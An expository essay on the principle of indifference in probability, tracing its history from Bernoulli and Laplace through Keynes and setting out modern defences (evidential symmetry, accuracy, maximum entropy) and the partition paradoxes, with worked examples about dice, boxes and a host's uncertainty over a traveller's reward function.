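# The principle of indifference and equal probabilities over unknown reward functions and outcomes

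## What the principle of indifference says

The principle of indifference is a rule for assigning probabilities under ignorance. It gives options equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them over the others. Suppose a person knows that a die has six faces, numbered 1 to 6, and that one of them will land uppermost, but knows nothing else about it, including how its weight is distributed and how it landed on earlier throws. The die may be fair, or it may be so badly loaded that it nearly always shows a four. But the person has no more reason to expect a four than a two, since any loading could favour either. Under the principle, the person should therefore have a degree of belief of 1/6 in each result.

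More generally, suppose there are n options, exactly one of which must be true, and a person has no reason to favour any of them. The principle gives each option a probability of 1/n, because the probabilities must be equal and add up to 1. An event that covers k of the options gets k/n, so an even number on the die gets 3/6. Since the nineteenth century, people have disputed whether a lack of reasons can determine a probability at all and, if it can, which list of options should get equal probabilities.

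### Credences, partitions and odds

A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is a little more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 in rain. The idea goes back at least to Jacob Bernoulli's *The Art of Conjecturing* (1713), which treated probability as a part of complete certainty, so that an outcome supported by three parts in five has 3/5 of certainty.

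Credences that behave as probabilities obey three rules, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov stated as axioms in 1933. No credence is below 0, a certainty gets 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of the credences in each. Other results follow by arithmetic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the probability that a die shows an odd number or a number below 4 is 3/6 + 3/6 − 2/6 = 4/6, where the subtraction stops the faces 1 and 3 from counting twice. But the axioms don't determine the starting values. A person can give 0.9 to the four and 0.02 to each of the other faces without breaking any of them. The principle of indifference is a proposal for choosing the starting values.

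A *partition* is a list of options of which exactly one must be true. The six faces of a die form a partition with six members, and "six" and "not six" form another with two. The principle gives no probabilities until someone chooses a partition, and many of its problems start with that choice. A *uniform distribution* gives equal weight to every member of a partition, such as 1/6 to each face, or, for a continuous quantity, to every interval of equal length. If a bus will come at some moment in the next ten minutes, and the distribution over that moment is uniform, the credence that it comes in the first two minutes is 0.2.

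A *prior* is a person's credence before taking some evidence into account, and *conditioning* is the standard way to update it. The credence in A given B is the credence in A and B together, divided by the credence in B. Suppose someone throws the die out of sight and truthfully reports an odd number. The prior for a 1 was 1/6 and the prior for an odd number was 3/6, so the new credence in a 1 is 1/6 divided by 3/6, which is 1/3.

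*A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), the English version of an essay Laplace published in 1814, makes the same point with three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white. A person who does not know which urn is which is about to draw from urn C. The probability of a black ball is 1/3. It rises to 1/2 if the person learns that urn A holds white balls, and to 1 if they then learn that urn B does too. The probability changes because the person's information changes, even though the contents of the urns stay the same.

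*Odds* are the ratio of the probability of one claim to that of another. For a fair die, the odds of rolling a six against not rolling one are 1/6 to 5/6, or 1 to 5.

### From equally possible cases to indifference

People used the principle long before it had a name. Bernoulli treated probability as a count of cases, and he saw that simple counting works only if the cases happen with equal ease; a case three times as easy as the others should count as three. He thought dice and slips of paper in an urn met this condition, but that counting was hopeless almost everywhere else. No one, he argued, could list the diseases that may attack a human body, or work out how much more easily plague kills than dropsy. He recommended observation for such problems. If two hundred out of three hundred men of the same age and build as Titius died within ten years, one may conclude that there are twice as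 many cases in which Titius dies in that time as cases in which he survives it.

He also said that options should no longer be treated equally once evidence favours one of them. In his example, three ships leave port and one is reported sunk. If we knew only the number of ships, we would judge each equally likely to be the one lost. But if we also knew that one ship was rotten with age, poorly equipped with sails and commanded by a new and inexperienced skipper, we would judge that ship more probably the one that sank.

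Laplace defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all possible cases, provided that the cases are "equally possible", meaning that we are equally undecided about them. He also knew that people could choose the cases badly. To find the probability of at least one head in two throws of a coin, Laplace counted four cases (two heads, heads then tails, tails then heads, two tails). Three of these are favourable, which gives 3/4, or odds of three to one. D'Alembert had counted only three cases (heads at once, tails then heads, two tails), reasoning that a head on the first throw makes the second unnecessary. Two of these are favourable, which gives 2/3, or odds of two to one.

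Laplace replied that d'Alembert's cases are not equally possible. Heads on the first throw has probability 1/2 and the other two cases have probability 1/4 each, so the probability of getting heads at least once is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. He was right about coins, but his reply relies on more than indecision. It assumes that heads and tails are equally likely on each throw and that the first throw doesn't affect the second. Someone who had only the two lists and knew nothing about how coins behave would still have to explain why the cases in one list should get equal probabilities and those in the other should not.

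The phrase "equally possible" raises a further difficulty. Possibility does not come in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in setting out the objection, so the phrase seems either to be confused or to mean "equally probable", in which case Laplace defined probability in terms of itself. Referring to reasons instead of possibilities only partly solves the problem. A person might have no evidence that bears on the options, but this hardly ever happens outside artificial examples, since people know quite a lot even about coins. Or the person might have evenly balanced evidence, but the obvious definition of "balanced" is that each option is equally probable given the evidence. This is a serious objection to indifference as a definition of probability. It is a weaker objection to indifference as a rule for people who already have the concept and want to know which numbers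 to use, though advice to give equal probability to whatever the evidence makes equally probable would not help them.

The principle's older name, the principle of insufficient reason, comes from one of its critics, Johannes von Kries (1853–1928). He was a renowned physiologist at Freiburg who also worked on the foundations of science, according to Rosenthal and Seck in *Johannes von Kries's Conception of Probability, its Roots, Impact, and Modern Developments*. *The Principle of Indifference*, a short undated history of the wording, traces the first proper statement of the rule as a principle to his 1886 book, which used that name. The name may be a play on Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, that nothing occurs without a cause or ground.

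Yet von Kries did not use the principle himself in *Principles of the Probability Calculus*. He preferred a theory of ranges, in which the probability of a result depends, roughly, on what share of the possible starting conditions lead to it. *Range Conception, Arbitrary Functions and Related Modern Approaches to Probability* argues that the classical conception missed that the equal possibility of a die's faces also depends on the die's physics, which symmetrical ignorance cannot establish.

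The economist John Maynard Keynes thought the old name clumsy and gave the principle its present one in 1921. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that if we know of no reason for picking one of several alternatives over another, then relative to that knowledge "the assertions of each of these alternatives have an equal probability". Because the probabilities are relative to knowledge, two people who know different things may both apply the rule correctly and get different numbers. Like the man who coined the old name, Keynes thought the rule unsound as it stood. He held that unguarded use of it leads to contradictions, and he would allow it only for options that do not divide further into options of the same kind.

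### Belief, chance and counting

Bernoulli makes three different claims about the die. The first is that there are as many cases as faces. The second is that the cases have equal tendencies to occur, since the faces are alike and the weight is even. The third is that there is no reason why one face should come up rather than another. All three are true of a well-made die, which makes them easy to confuse, but in other situations one can be true without the others.

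A six-faced die has six possible outcomes, whether or not it is loaded. The physical chance of each outcome depends on the die and how it is thrown, not on anyone's opinion, and long runs of throws give evidence of what that chance is. The principle of indifference is a rule about belief. It concerns how confident a person ought to be, given what that person knows, which is distinct from how confident the person actually is.

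A loaded die shows the difference between chance and credence. Suppose a person knows that one face comes up half the time and each of the other five a tenth of the time, but has no idea which face is the heavy one. They know that no face has a chance of 1/6. But they have a credence of 1/6 that six is the heavy face and 5/6 that it is not, so their credence in a six on the next throw is 1/6 × 1/2 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/6. If the throw comes up six, conditioning raises their credence that six is the heavy face from 1/6 to 1/2, and their credence in another six from 1/6 to 0.3. Someone who knew the die was fair would stay at 1/6. Before the first throw, both people had the same credence in a six and should have been willing to take the same bets, but only the second person knew that 1/6 was also the die's chance of landing on six.

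The number of ways an event can happen shows how often to expect it only when something in the world makes those ways comparably likely. For example, the total of two dice can take eleven values, from 2 to 12, but with fair dice the chance of a 7 is 6/36 and the chance of a 12 is 1/36. Counting the totals would not reveal this difference. Counting Laplace's thirty-six pairs of faces gives the right answer because the dice and the way they are thrown make the pairs equally likely.

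### Ignorance about what an agent wants

The unknown can be an agent's goals as well as the roll of a die. An *agent* is anything that chooses between actions in pursuit of goals, and there are two common ways to express those goals as numbers.

A *utility function* assigns a number to each final outcome, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value, which is the average of these numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Suppose a traveller will end up in one of three places, and she assigns 1 to the coast, 0.4 to the mountains and 0 to the city. Given a choice between a sure ticket to the mountains and a raffle ticket that leads to the coast or the city with equal probability, she compares 0.4 with 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5 and takes the raffle ticket. If she had assigned 0.6 to the mountains, she would have taken the sure ticket, even though her ranking of the places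 would have been the same.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state the agent can be in, and the agent tries to make the total over time as large as possible (many models give later rewards somewhat less weight). The same three numbers can now stand for the reward from a day in each place. The traveller has three days and must spend one in the city before she can reach the coast. Three days in the mountains give a total of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. One day in the city and two on the coast give 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so she goes through the city to the coast. Under a utility function, only the place where she ended up would have counted.

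Suppose that a host has to book the trip before the traveller arrives and knows nothing of her tastes. He can represent his uncertainty with a *reward distribution*, which is a probability distribution over the reward functions an agent might have. He can then add up the credence of all the functions on which a given booking would be best, state the odds between two bookings, and condition on new evidence, such as a letter saying that she hates heights. He can also weigh a small risk of a miserable holiday against a larger risk of a dull one. If he instead guessed one reward function and booked as if it were hers, he could not weigh those risks or show how uncertain his guess was.

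The crudest version uses only her order of preference. There are six ways to rank three places, and a host with no reason to favour any ranking could give each a probability of 1/6, as with the faces of the die. But rankings leave out how much more she likes one place than another, which the host needs to know for bookings that involve risk or several days. If each place can have any value from 0 to 1, there are infinitely many reward functions, and he needs a way to spread his credence over all of them.

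As with the die, the host's even spread over the rankings implies nothing about how the traveller came by her tastes. Perhaps she grew up by the sea, and nearly everyone who did so puts the coast first. Her upbringing would then have made that preference very likely, without the host knowing it. A distribution that describes his ignorance may differ greatly from one that describes how such travellers acquire their preferences, so we need a reason to draw conclusions about the second from the first.

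## Arguments for giving unknown options equal probability

Two people can have the same credence even if only one of them knows the chance. Suppose a casino inspector knows from many thousands of tosses that a coin is fair. A tourist has a bent coin that lands on one side 80 per cent of the time, but he doesn't know which side. Each should have a credence of 1/2 that their own coin will land heads on the next toss.

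If each then gets six heads in ten tosses, the inspector's credence in heads stays at 1/2. For the tourist, that result is sixteen times as probable if his coin favours heads as if it favours tails. His credence that it favours heads therefore rises to 16/17, and his credence in heads on the next toss rises to 13/17, or about 0.76. So an argument that justifies a credence of 1/2 for one of them may not justify it for the other.

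### Symmetry and ignorance

In *Ignorance and Indifference*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2008) distinguishes the principle of indifference from a rule of physical symmetry that is easily confused with it. The symmetry rule gives outcomes equal weight when every fact that favours one has a counterpart that favours each of the others. Norton thinks this rule is the more reliable guide in the familiar cases of dice and darts.

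Michael Strevens, in *Inferring Probabilities from Symmetries* (1998), argued that people who infer equal chances from a symmetrical device are relying on what they know of its physics rather than on their ignorance. For example, suppose a wheel of fortune is half red and half black, and a croupier's pushes carry it between ten and eleven full turns. Pushes near eleven turns are three times as common as pushes near ten, and the frequency rises steadily in between. If the red half comes first, the wheel stops on red in only 37.5 per cent of spins. If the wheel instead has twenty equal sectors, alternately red and black, the figure rises to 48.75 per cent. A slightly harder push now moves the wheel from one colour to the other, so the croupier's habits have little effect on the chance of red.

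Someone who knows the layout of the wheel and roughly how people push wheels can therefore expect a chance near 1/2 before seeing a single spin. That argument requires a good deal of knowledge. The host knows nothing of his guest's tastes, so he needs a different argument for giving equal credence to the coast, the mountains and the city.

Defenders of the principle disagree about when it applies. Gallow (2023) explains in *Indifference to anti-Humean chances* that Keynes and the philosopher Roger White require equal credence only when the evidence bears on the options symmetrically. They can leave open whether having no evidence meets that condition. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued for a more demanding rule, that anyone without evidence should spread credence equally over all the possibilities they recognise.

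Jon Williamson's *Justifying the principle of indifference* (2018) presents a still stronger version, which requires equal credences whenever the evidence is compatible with them. Suppose an experiment has three possible results, and a person learns only that the chance of the first lies between 0.3 and 0.9. This evidence is not symmetric between the results, but it allows a chance of 1/3 for each, so Williamson's version requires a credence of 1/3 in each. It rules out giving the first result a credence of 0.6, the middle of the range.

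### Equal evidence, equal credence

White's defence, in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010), relies on a link between evidence and confidence. The argument has three premises:

1. The person's evidence gives no more reason to believe any one of the options than any other.
2. If the evidence gives no more reason to believe one claim than another, the person should be equally confident in both.
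3. Exactly one of the options is true, and the person's credences obey the rules of probability.

It follows that each of n options should get a credence of 1/n. The physicist E. T. Jaynes reached the same result with an argument about labels, which Norton sets out. If we have no idea which option is true, swapping the labels on two options should not change our beliefs, so the two must have equal probability. Since this holds for every pair, all n probabilities are equal.

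The second premise is hard to deny in simple cases. If the host had a credence of 0.5 that his guest prefers the coast and 0.25 that she prefers the mountains, he ought to be able to say why, and he can't. But "no more reason" could mean either that the evidence is evenly balanced or that it can't be compared. Suppose a detective has a fingerprint that points to the cook and a motive that points to the gardener, and she can't tell which is stronger evidence. If they were exactly balanced, even the slightest extra clue against the gardener should make her suspect him more than the cook. Yet a neighbour's vague memory of muddy boots would probably leave her just as unable to decide. If so, her evidence was not evenly balanced, and it is unclear why she should give the two suspects equal credence.

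White can reply by asking what else the reasoner should believe. If she is more confident that the cook did it, she is treating her evidence as favouring that conclusion when it doesn't. If she doesn't assign a single probability, she needs another account of uncertainty. The best-known alternative is imprecise credence, and White used a puzzle about a coin to argue that it has strange consequences.

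This reply shows that the detective's evidence does not support an uneven credence, but not that it supports an even one. Perhaps different detectives could reasonably have different credences. *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that White's defence of indifference fails, as do his separate arguments against this more permissive view.

Norton accepts the link between reasons and belief, which he considers close to a platitude, but rejects the third premise. He thinks that a completely ignorant person should believe every claim that could be true or false to the same degree, including both "she prefers the coast" and "she prefers the coast or the mountains". No probabilities can do this for all three places, because the probability of "the coast or the mountains" is the sum of the probabilities of "the coast" and "the mountains". Norton concludes that complete ignorance is not a probability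 distribution. His view represents complete ignorance better than assigning 1/3 to each place does, but the host can't multiply Norton's degree of belief by the value of a holiday, so he can't use it to compare the expected values of two bookings.

### Keeping the worst error small

Pettigrew argues from the aim of having accurate credences in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*. In *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, Pettigrew (2018) describes three ingredients of arguments of this type: a measure of inaccuracy, a decision rule, and a theorem about which credences the rule selects.

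He favours the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and its ideal value, 1 for a true option and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. Suppose the host has a credence of 1/3 in each of the three places. Whichever place his guest prefers, the host's score is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.667. If he instead has 0.5 in the coast and 0.25 in each of the others, his score is 0.375 if she prefers the coast, but 0.25 + 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.875 if she prefers the mountains or the city.

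| Credence in coast, mountains, city | Score if coast | Score if mountains | Score if city | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The decision rule is to choose the credences with the lowest worst-case score. Under the Brier score, this rule always selects the uniform distribution. If c is the credence in the true option, the Brier score is 1 − 2c plus the sum of the squares of all the credences. The score is worst when the true option has the lowest credence. With n options, the lowest credence is at most 1/n, and the sum of the squares is at least 1/n. The worst score is therefore at least 1 − 2/n + 1/n = 1 − 1/n, and only equal credences achieve this minimum.

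The mathematics is not in dispute, but the decision rule is much stronger than the one behind some other accuracy arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of someone who has a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation. Their Brier score is 0.52 whether or not the claim is true, whereas credences of 0.5 in each would score 0.5 either way. A person who cares about accuracy has no reason to keep credences that are certain to do worse. But the host's credences of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 do much better than equal ones if his guest prefers the coast. We can call them irrational only if he ought to care more about the possible loss of accuracy than about the possible gain.

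We don't usually choose by the worst case alone. People will cross a road to collect a prize, for example, even though they could be hit by a car. According to *Testing Minimax for Rational Ignorant Agents* (2017), Pettigrew applies the worst-case rule only when a person first forms beliefs, and gives no argument for it, treating the caution behind it as "normative bedrock". The restriction makes some sense, because people who don't yet have credences can't use them to work out which credences have the lowest expected error. They need a different rule, but it doesn't follow that they should look only at the worst case.

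They might give some weight to the best case too. Myrvold (2017) notes in *Learning is a Risky Business* that Pettigrew also considered this option. Suppose the host averages his best and worst scores. Equal credences get 0.667, while credences of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 get (0.375 + 0.875)/2 = 0.625, the lowest possible average. So a host who is only moderately cautious should not have equal credences. He should raise his credence in one of the three places to 0.5, though he has no reason to pick that place over the others. Anyone who rejects the averaging rule because this seems absurd is relying on White's premise that the host's credences should not favour an option arbitrarily, which the accuracy argument was supposed to do without.

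The philosopher William James thought that we form beliefs with two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) argues that the relative weight we give these aims affects both which decision rule we should use and how we should measure the value of our credences. If more than one weighting is reasonable, more than one set of starting credences may be reasonable too. Pettigrew's later position is close to this. Wolfgang Schwarz summarises it in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality* as the view that different rational priors reflect different attitudes to the risk of error.

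Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, therefore permits the uniform prior but no longer requires it. He changed his position partly in response to Myrvold's objection that equal credences, as Pettigrew first formulated them, make it impossible to learn from experience. The original argument was meant to show that everyone without evidence should have equal credences, but the later one shows only that sufficiently cautious people should.

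Another problem is that defenders of the accuracy programme use different decision rules to support different requirements on credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* reports Christopher Meacham's argument that these rules might be incompatible. Someone can accept the rule that certain loss is irrational without being committed to guarding against the worst case.

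### Adding as little information as possible

Neither argument helps much when people know something, but not enough to determine the probabilities. In two 1957 papers, Jaynes proposed a rule for this situation that also covers complete ignorance. It uses *entropy*, a measure of the uncertainty in a probability distribution.

If an option with probability p turns out to be true, its surprise is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p. This is 0 for a certainty, 1 for a probability of 1/2 and 2 for a probability of 1/4. Entropy is the average surprise, with each option weighted by its probability. Three options with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. The entropy is 1.585 if each option has probability 1/3, and 0 if one option is certain.

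Jaynes assumes that our probabilities should reflect the information we have and no more, and that entropy measures how much information a distribution leaves out. If we chose a distribution with less entropy than our information allows, we would be acting as if we knew something we don't. He concludes that we should choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with what we know.

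When we know only that one of n options is true, maximizing entropy gives the uniform distribution. Entropy is the average of log(1/p), weighting each option by its probability p. The average of a set of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, and the average of 1/p with the same weights is n. So entropy is at most log n, and it reaches log n only when all the probabilities are equal.

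In Jaynes's best-known example, we know only that the average result of a die over a very large number of throws is 4.5. A fair die would average 3.5, so equal probabilities are no longer possible, but many other distributions would fit. The die might show four half the time and five the other half, or six 70 per cent of the time and one 30 per cent. The distribution with the highest entropy makes each number about 1.449 times as probable as the next lower number.

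| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average unknown | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Average 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The multiplier is constant because maximising entropy with the total probability and the average held fixed requires the logarithm of the probability to change by the same amount from each face to the next. The total and the average then determine its value. If the average had been 3.5, the multiplier would have been 1 and every face would have had probability 1/6. Equal probability is therefore a special case of Jaynes's rule.

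But these probabilities do seem to add something to what we know. They make a six more than six times as probable as a one, which doesn't follow from the average of 4.5. A die that shows only fours and fives could have the same average. Even the uniform distribution assigns specific probabilities, such as 1/2 for an even number. It may be the least informative distribution by one measure, but we still need a reason to base our credences on that measure.

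Graham Wallis suggested a reason for maximising entropy to Jaynes in 1962. We divide the total probability into a huge number of equal grains and throw them at random into buckets, one for each option. If the result conflicts with what we know, we discard it and start again. As the grains become finer, the most probable remaining result is the distribution with the highest entropy. This explains the entropy formula without mentioning information, but the buckets are all the same size, so each grain is equally likely to land in any of them. Because the argument starts from indifference between the options, it can't give someone who doubts the principle a reason to accept it.

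Williamson offers a different reason, which is that high entropy protects us against loss. He supposes that we don't yet know what decisions we will face, and asks what loss we should anticipate from having credence p in a claim that turns out to be true. The loss should be zero when p is 1, grow as p falls, and depend only on our credence in that claim. When two questions are independent, the losses on them should add up. Since the probabilities of independent claims multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, these conditions lead to a loss proportional to the logarithm of 1/p, which is the surprise that entropy averages.

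Jaynes's die shows why this favours high entropy. With the probabilities in the table, our loss is 4.20 if a one comes up, and it falls by 0.535 for each step up to the next face. As long as the real chances average 4.5, which is 3.5 steps above a one, our expected loss is 4.20 − 3.5 × 0.535 = 2.33, whatever those chances are. Any other credences would do worse if the real chances were the ones in the table, so no other credences can guarantee an expected loss as low as 2.33. Someone who believed only in fours and fives would have an infinite loss if a six came up, because they had given it a probability of 0. Williamson's own theorem also covers losses on broader claims, such as "an even number", and uses a generalised form of entropy, which is again highest for the uniform distribution.

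This argument improves on the idea of adding no information because it gives us a reason to care about entropy. But like Pettigrew's original argument, it relies on the worst case, so someone willing to risk a larger loss in some cases for a smaller one in others can reject both. It also depends on not knowing which decisions are coming. If someone knows that the only bet on offer is about sixes, the loss they face may not be logarithmic.

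The same mathematics works if we replace "loss" with "inaccuracy", but Williamson argues against interpreting it that way. He accepts *evidentialism*, the view that, for the pursuit of truth, beliefs are rational if and only if they are compatible with the evidence. A person with no evidence could give one of three options a credence of 0 without contradicting any evidence. Equal credences go beyond the evidence, so he thinks only practical considerations can require them.

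Williamson's example is a patient who knows that her chance of surviving cancer is 0.8 if she has a certain genetic profile, and that her chance of having this profile is 0.7. Her chance of survival is therefore at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and at most 0.56 + 0.3 = 0.86. Williamson supposes that confidence in surviving improves a patient's chances, which gives her a practical reason to choose 0.86. Her doctor, who wants to limit the worst expected loss, has a reason to choose the midpoint, 0.71. The evidence doesn't support either number over the other. If Williamson is right, the principle of indifference helps the doctor manage risk but doesn't help him estimate how likely his patient is to survive.

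### The list of options

White's argument, Pettigrew's and the argument from entropy all require someone to have already chosen a partition, which divides the possibilities into a list of options. White's first premise compares the options on that list. The Brier score, as used here, adds one squared error for each option, and entropy has one term for each. Williamson assumes a finite set of the most detailed possibilities that a person can express, and requires the scoring to treat them alike. A person with a different vocabulary could start from a different set.

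Suppose we know nothing about a die and list only "six" and "not six" instead of its six faces. If our evidence gives no more reason to believe one than the other, White's argument gives a six a credence of 1/2 instead of 1/6. Equal credences also have the lowest worst-case Brier score (0.5) and the highest entropy (1 bit). It may seem obvious that "not six" covers more possibilities, but that affects the calculations only if we list those possibilities separately. Norton concludes that we can properly give options equal probability only when our ignorance is incomplete, because we need to know enough to identify the right partition.

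## How the list of options changes the answer

Suppose a sealed box holds one object, either a spoon or a ball that is red, blue or green. A person who knows only this can list the possibilities by kind (spoon, ball) or by item (spoon, red ball, blue ball, green ball). The principle of indifference gives the spoon a credence of 1/2 on the first list and 1/4 on the second. If the person instead asks only whether the box holds the blue ball, the principle gives the blue ball 1/2 and the other three items 1/2 combined.

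| List | Spoon | Red ball | Blue ball | Green ball | Any ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon, ball | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| The four items | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Blue ball, anything else | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The credences in the four items add up to 1 in each row, so each row is coherent, but the rows can lead to different decisions. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) compares two options whose value depends on an unknown state of the world. The first option is worth 8 in one state and 2 in the other, and the second is worth 1 and 7. Suppose the box holds a spoon in the first state and a ball in the second. Someone who divides their credence equally between the two kinds expects 5 from the first option and 4 from the second, so they take the first. Someone who divides it equally among the four items expects 3.5 and 5.5, so they take the second. The colour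 of the ball affects neither payoff, yet listing the colours separately reverses the choice. The paper objects to equal probabilities on the ground that a preference should not depend on whether someone has split a state into duplicates.

### Applying the principle to every list

We can't avoid choosing a list by applying the principle to all of them, as an example in Keynes's *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) shows. Suppose we know nothing about the colour of a book. We have no more reason to think that it is red than that it is not, so "red" gets 1/2. By the same reasoning, "black" gets 1/2 against "not black", and "blue" gets 1/2 against "not blue". Since the book has only one colour, our credence that it is red, black or blue must be the sum of the three, which is 3/2, but no probability can be greater than 1. Any one of the three pairs would have been coherent alone.

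Keynes argued that a defender can't block this use of the principle by citing, as relevant evidence, our knowledge that a book can't be two colours at once. He said this is knowledge about colours, not about the book, and if it were enough to block the principle, we could use the principle only for statements we didn't understand. He also had a version that doesn't need exclusive colours. Suppose we start from ignorance and give 1/2 to both "this thing is red" and "this thing is a red book". Our credence that the thing is a book, given that it is red, is then 1/2 divided by 1/2, which is 1, so we are certain that if the thing is red, it is a book.

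Norton traces all such paradoxes to redescribing the options, typically by merging or splitting them. In another of Keynes's examples, a man lives in France, Ireland or Great Britain, so the principle of indifference assigns France a credence of 1/3. If we merge Ireland and Great Britain into the British Isles, France gets 1/2. But the two lists differ in length, so perhaps only one of them is right.

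Norton's *Problems for Probability* describes a diamond-shaped board of thirteen squares, with rows of one, three, five, three and one, and columns of the same lengths. Someone has chosen a square, and we don't know how. If we give each row a probability of 1/5, the top and bottom squares each get 1/5, because each is a row by itself. Both are in the middle column, so that column gets at least 2/5. But if we give each column 1/5, the middle column gets only 1/5. A quarter turn of the board swaps the rows and the columns, so we have no reason to prefer the list of rows to the list of columns, or the reverse.

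We could still ignore both lists and give each square 1/13. Some lists do seem better than others. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, imagines a stranger with a playing card in his pocket. We could divide the possibilities into a three, a four and anything else, and then divide the fours into clubs and other suits. The four of clubs would get 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, but almost anyone would say 1/52, because we know what a pack contains. Someone who had never seen playing cards would have no reason to choose 52. To repair the principle, we therefore have to identify the better list using only what an ignorant person could know.

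### Options that do not divide further

Keynes thought the contradictions arose because some options contained several smaller options of the same sort. He proposed that we should not apply the principle to a pair of options if we know how to split either of them into two narrower options that

- have the same form as the original pair,
- exclude each other, and
- are both possible given the evidence.

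Options have the same form if they fill the same blank in a sentence, such as "the man lives in ...". "The man lives in the British Isles" splits into two options of this form, "the man lives in Great Britain" and "the man lives in Ireland", so we can't give it the same credence as "the man lives in France" by indifference alone.

Keynes's condition also excludes the list "red" and "not red", since "not red" covers black and blue. Someone who knows nothing about the book can still reject this list, because they only need to understand the words, and Keynes counted that understanding as part of our evidence. *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), a draft paper defending Laplace's definition of probability, applies the same reasoning to a card from an ordinary pack. "Not a spade" divides into hearts, clubs and diamonds, but "a spade" can't be divided into suits, so a spade should not get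 1/2.

Using the condition to find the right list is harder. "The box holds a ball" splits into "the box holds a red ball" and "the box holds a blue or green ball", so the condition seems to reject the list of kinds and leave us with the four items. But we could instead use the form "the object's kind is ..." and define kinds so that none includes another. Then neither "spoon" nor "ball" divides into options of the same form, and each gets 1/2. Keynes allowed a similar definition for countries. He wrote that if no country can include two others, a person is as likely to live in one as in another, given suitable background assumptions. In *Mr Keynes on Probability*, Frank Ramsey (1922) did not think Keynes had stated precise conditions for using the principle.

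Keynes's requirement that the evidence bear on the options symmetrically might help. We know that the ball could be any of three colours and we know nothing similar about the spoon, so our evidence about the two kinds is not symmetrical. But we still have to decide whether the difference is relevant. Keynes illustrated this with an urn of black and white balls. We usually assume that colour doesn't affect which ball someone draws, but it does if the black balls are iron, the white balls are tin and the person uses a magnet. Keynes accepted that no mechanical rule could replace such judgements.

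His judgement about subdivisions seems to change within the chapter. When he introduces the countries example, he doubts that knowing the British Isles have two parts gives us any reason to think a man more likely to live there than in France. But when he defends his condition, he treats a difference in the number of similar parts as relevant. Either view could be right about the box, depending on how someone filled it, and a person who knows only what it might contain can't tell which.

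Keynes also admitted that we often can't reach indivisible options, and that our evidence may not be symmetrical between the ones we do reach. Even where his condition works, it has a drawback. *On the Principle of Indifference* reports the philosopher Henry Kyburg's objection that the same reasoning, applied to repeated draws from an urn, would prevent us from learning anything about later draws from earlier ones.

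### The most detailed list

A simpler rule is to use the finest partition, the list with the most specific options. Suppose two coins lie on a table. If we count heads, there are three possibilities (none, one, two), and each gets a probability of 1/3. If we record which side each coin shows, there are four, and each gets 1/4. Laplace used the longer list to correct d'Alembert.

Norton points out that the longer list is right for tossed coins because we know that the tosses are fair and independent. If we know only that two coins are on display, we don't have that information. They might belong to a collector, who would probably want to show both sides of the design. In that case, one head and one tail would be close to certain, and giving equal probabilities to the options on either list would be badly wrong. The options on a more detailed list aren't necessarily equally probable.

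The rule also requires the division to stop somewhere. Norton's counterexample is the colour of the book. Visible light has wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres. We can halve the range from 400 to 440, halve each part again, and continue without end, so there is no finest list of colours.

A list of objects can have the same problem. Suppose we learn that balls come in five sizes and spoons in two. The most detailed list now has fifteen possible balls and two possible spoons, so our credence in a spoon falls from 1/4 to 2/17, or about 0.12. If we then learn that each of those spoons might have any of thirty engraved patterns, the list has sixty spoons and fifteen balls, and our credence rises to 60/75, or 0.8. We have learned only that the object in the box might vary in ways we had not considered. We could argue that the engravings shouldn't count because they don't affect which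 object went into the box, but that assumes something about how someone packed it.

The world may limit how finely we can divide things. Keynes discusses a proposal by A. Nitsche that, for measured quantities, we should count the smallest physically distinguishable intervals. Keynes allows that this might give the correct answer, but replies that someone who doesn't know how many such intervals there are has no reason to depart from a cruder division. Likewise, a person with no evidence about the objects in a box doesn't know where the divisions end, even if a physicist might.

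### Causes before effects

Huemer thinks we should prefer the list whose options are at the most basic level of explanation, regardless of its length. He would give those options equal credence and derive the other credences from them. Causes are more basic than their effects, earlier events than later ones, and the parts of an object than the whole.

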